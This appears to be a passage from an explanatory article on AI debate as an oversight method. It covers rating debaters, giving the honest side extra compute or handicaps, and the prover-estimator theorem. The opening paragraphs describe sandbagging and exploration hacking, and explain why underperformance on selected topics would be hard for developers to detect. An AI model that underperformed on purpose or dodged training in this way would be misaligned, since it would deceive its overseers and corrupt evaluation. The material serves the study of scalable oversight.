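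A more capable model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. If D is really 200 points stronger than its rating suggests, pairing it with an opponent that has the same rating produces the 36% win rate from the earlier illustration. In a related problem, exploration hacking, a model avoids trying behaviour that training would reward, so that training can't reinforce it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues set out to build debaters that did this by persistently underperforming on some topics but not others.

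Selective underperformance would be hard to see in an overall rating. If a debater wins half its debates on 95% of topics but only a tenth on the rest, its overall win rate is 48%. That lowers its rating by about 14 points, and developers would need about 2,500 debates to notice. They could rate each topic separately, but they would have to guess which topics mattered and run many more debates.

### Giving the honest side more time

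Developers could also compensate for a stronger liar by giving the honest side more computing time, which it could use to reason longer in private or to draft several arguments and choose the best. This helps most when the honest side could find the flaw in the liar's argument but hasn't looked long enough.

To set the right amount of extra time, developers would have to measure how many rating points it adds. If each doubling of private reasoning added 30 points, making up a 100-point deficit would take about ten times as much reasoning, and a 200-point deficit about 100 times as much. The gain may also differ between easy test questions and hard ones. A few more minutes may be enough to find a decisive quotation on an easy question, but on a hard one the honest side may lack a fact that the liar knows, or face an obfuscated argument whose flaw would take impractically long to find.

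Extra time for private reasoning also differs from extra words in the debate. A longer speech can win because its length impresses the judge, which would help the honest side without improving its evidence. The early DeepMind critics gained this advantage before the researchers limited their length.

### Making the honest side stronger on purpose

If a handicap can bring the honest side level with the liar, a larger one could put it ahead. That lead would be better than equality if developers could be sure of giving the handicap to the right side. Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage and judges to be right more than 90% of the time. In Elo terms, a 90% win rate needs a lead of about 380 points. If arguing for the truth is worth only 100 points, 280 points of extra skill could make up the difference.

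Debate is for questions where nobody knows which side is honest. Suppose developers guess, and give 200 extra points to the side they think is right. With a truth advantage of 100, the honest side wins 85% of the time if they guess correctly and 36% if they guess wrong. With equal debaters, it would win 64% of the time. The extra points therefore raise the honest side's average win rate only if more than about 57% of the guesses are right.

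Even if the average result is good, people are likely to guess wrong on questions where the truth is surprising, and those are the questions where they most need help. The handicap would then strengthen the popular mistake and train the model to defend it. Where developers have an answer key, they can use it to reward correct answers directly.

Choosing a debater that people already trust doesn't avoid the problem. If people had good reason to trust a model as capable as the dishonest debater, they could ask that model for the answer without holding a debate. The models easiest to trust may be older and weaker, which would give the dishonest debater an advantage in skill.

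Developers can more safely give an advantage to a role, because they know in advance which debater is the proposer and which is the critic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the debaters different roles, where one proposes and defends a solution while the other looks for flaws and judges how plausible the evidence is. But a stronger critic helps the honest side when the solution is wrong and hurts it when the solution is right.

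The prover-estimator theorem is an exception to the need for equal capability. Extra computing power helps an honest estimator, but an honest prover with a stable argument still gets its guaranteed minimum reward against a stronger estimator. Developers could therefore give the estimator more computing power without knowing which side is honest. The guarantee covers only computing power, so a more persuasive estimator could still mislead a human judge in the final round.
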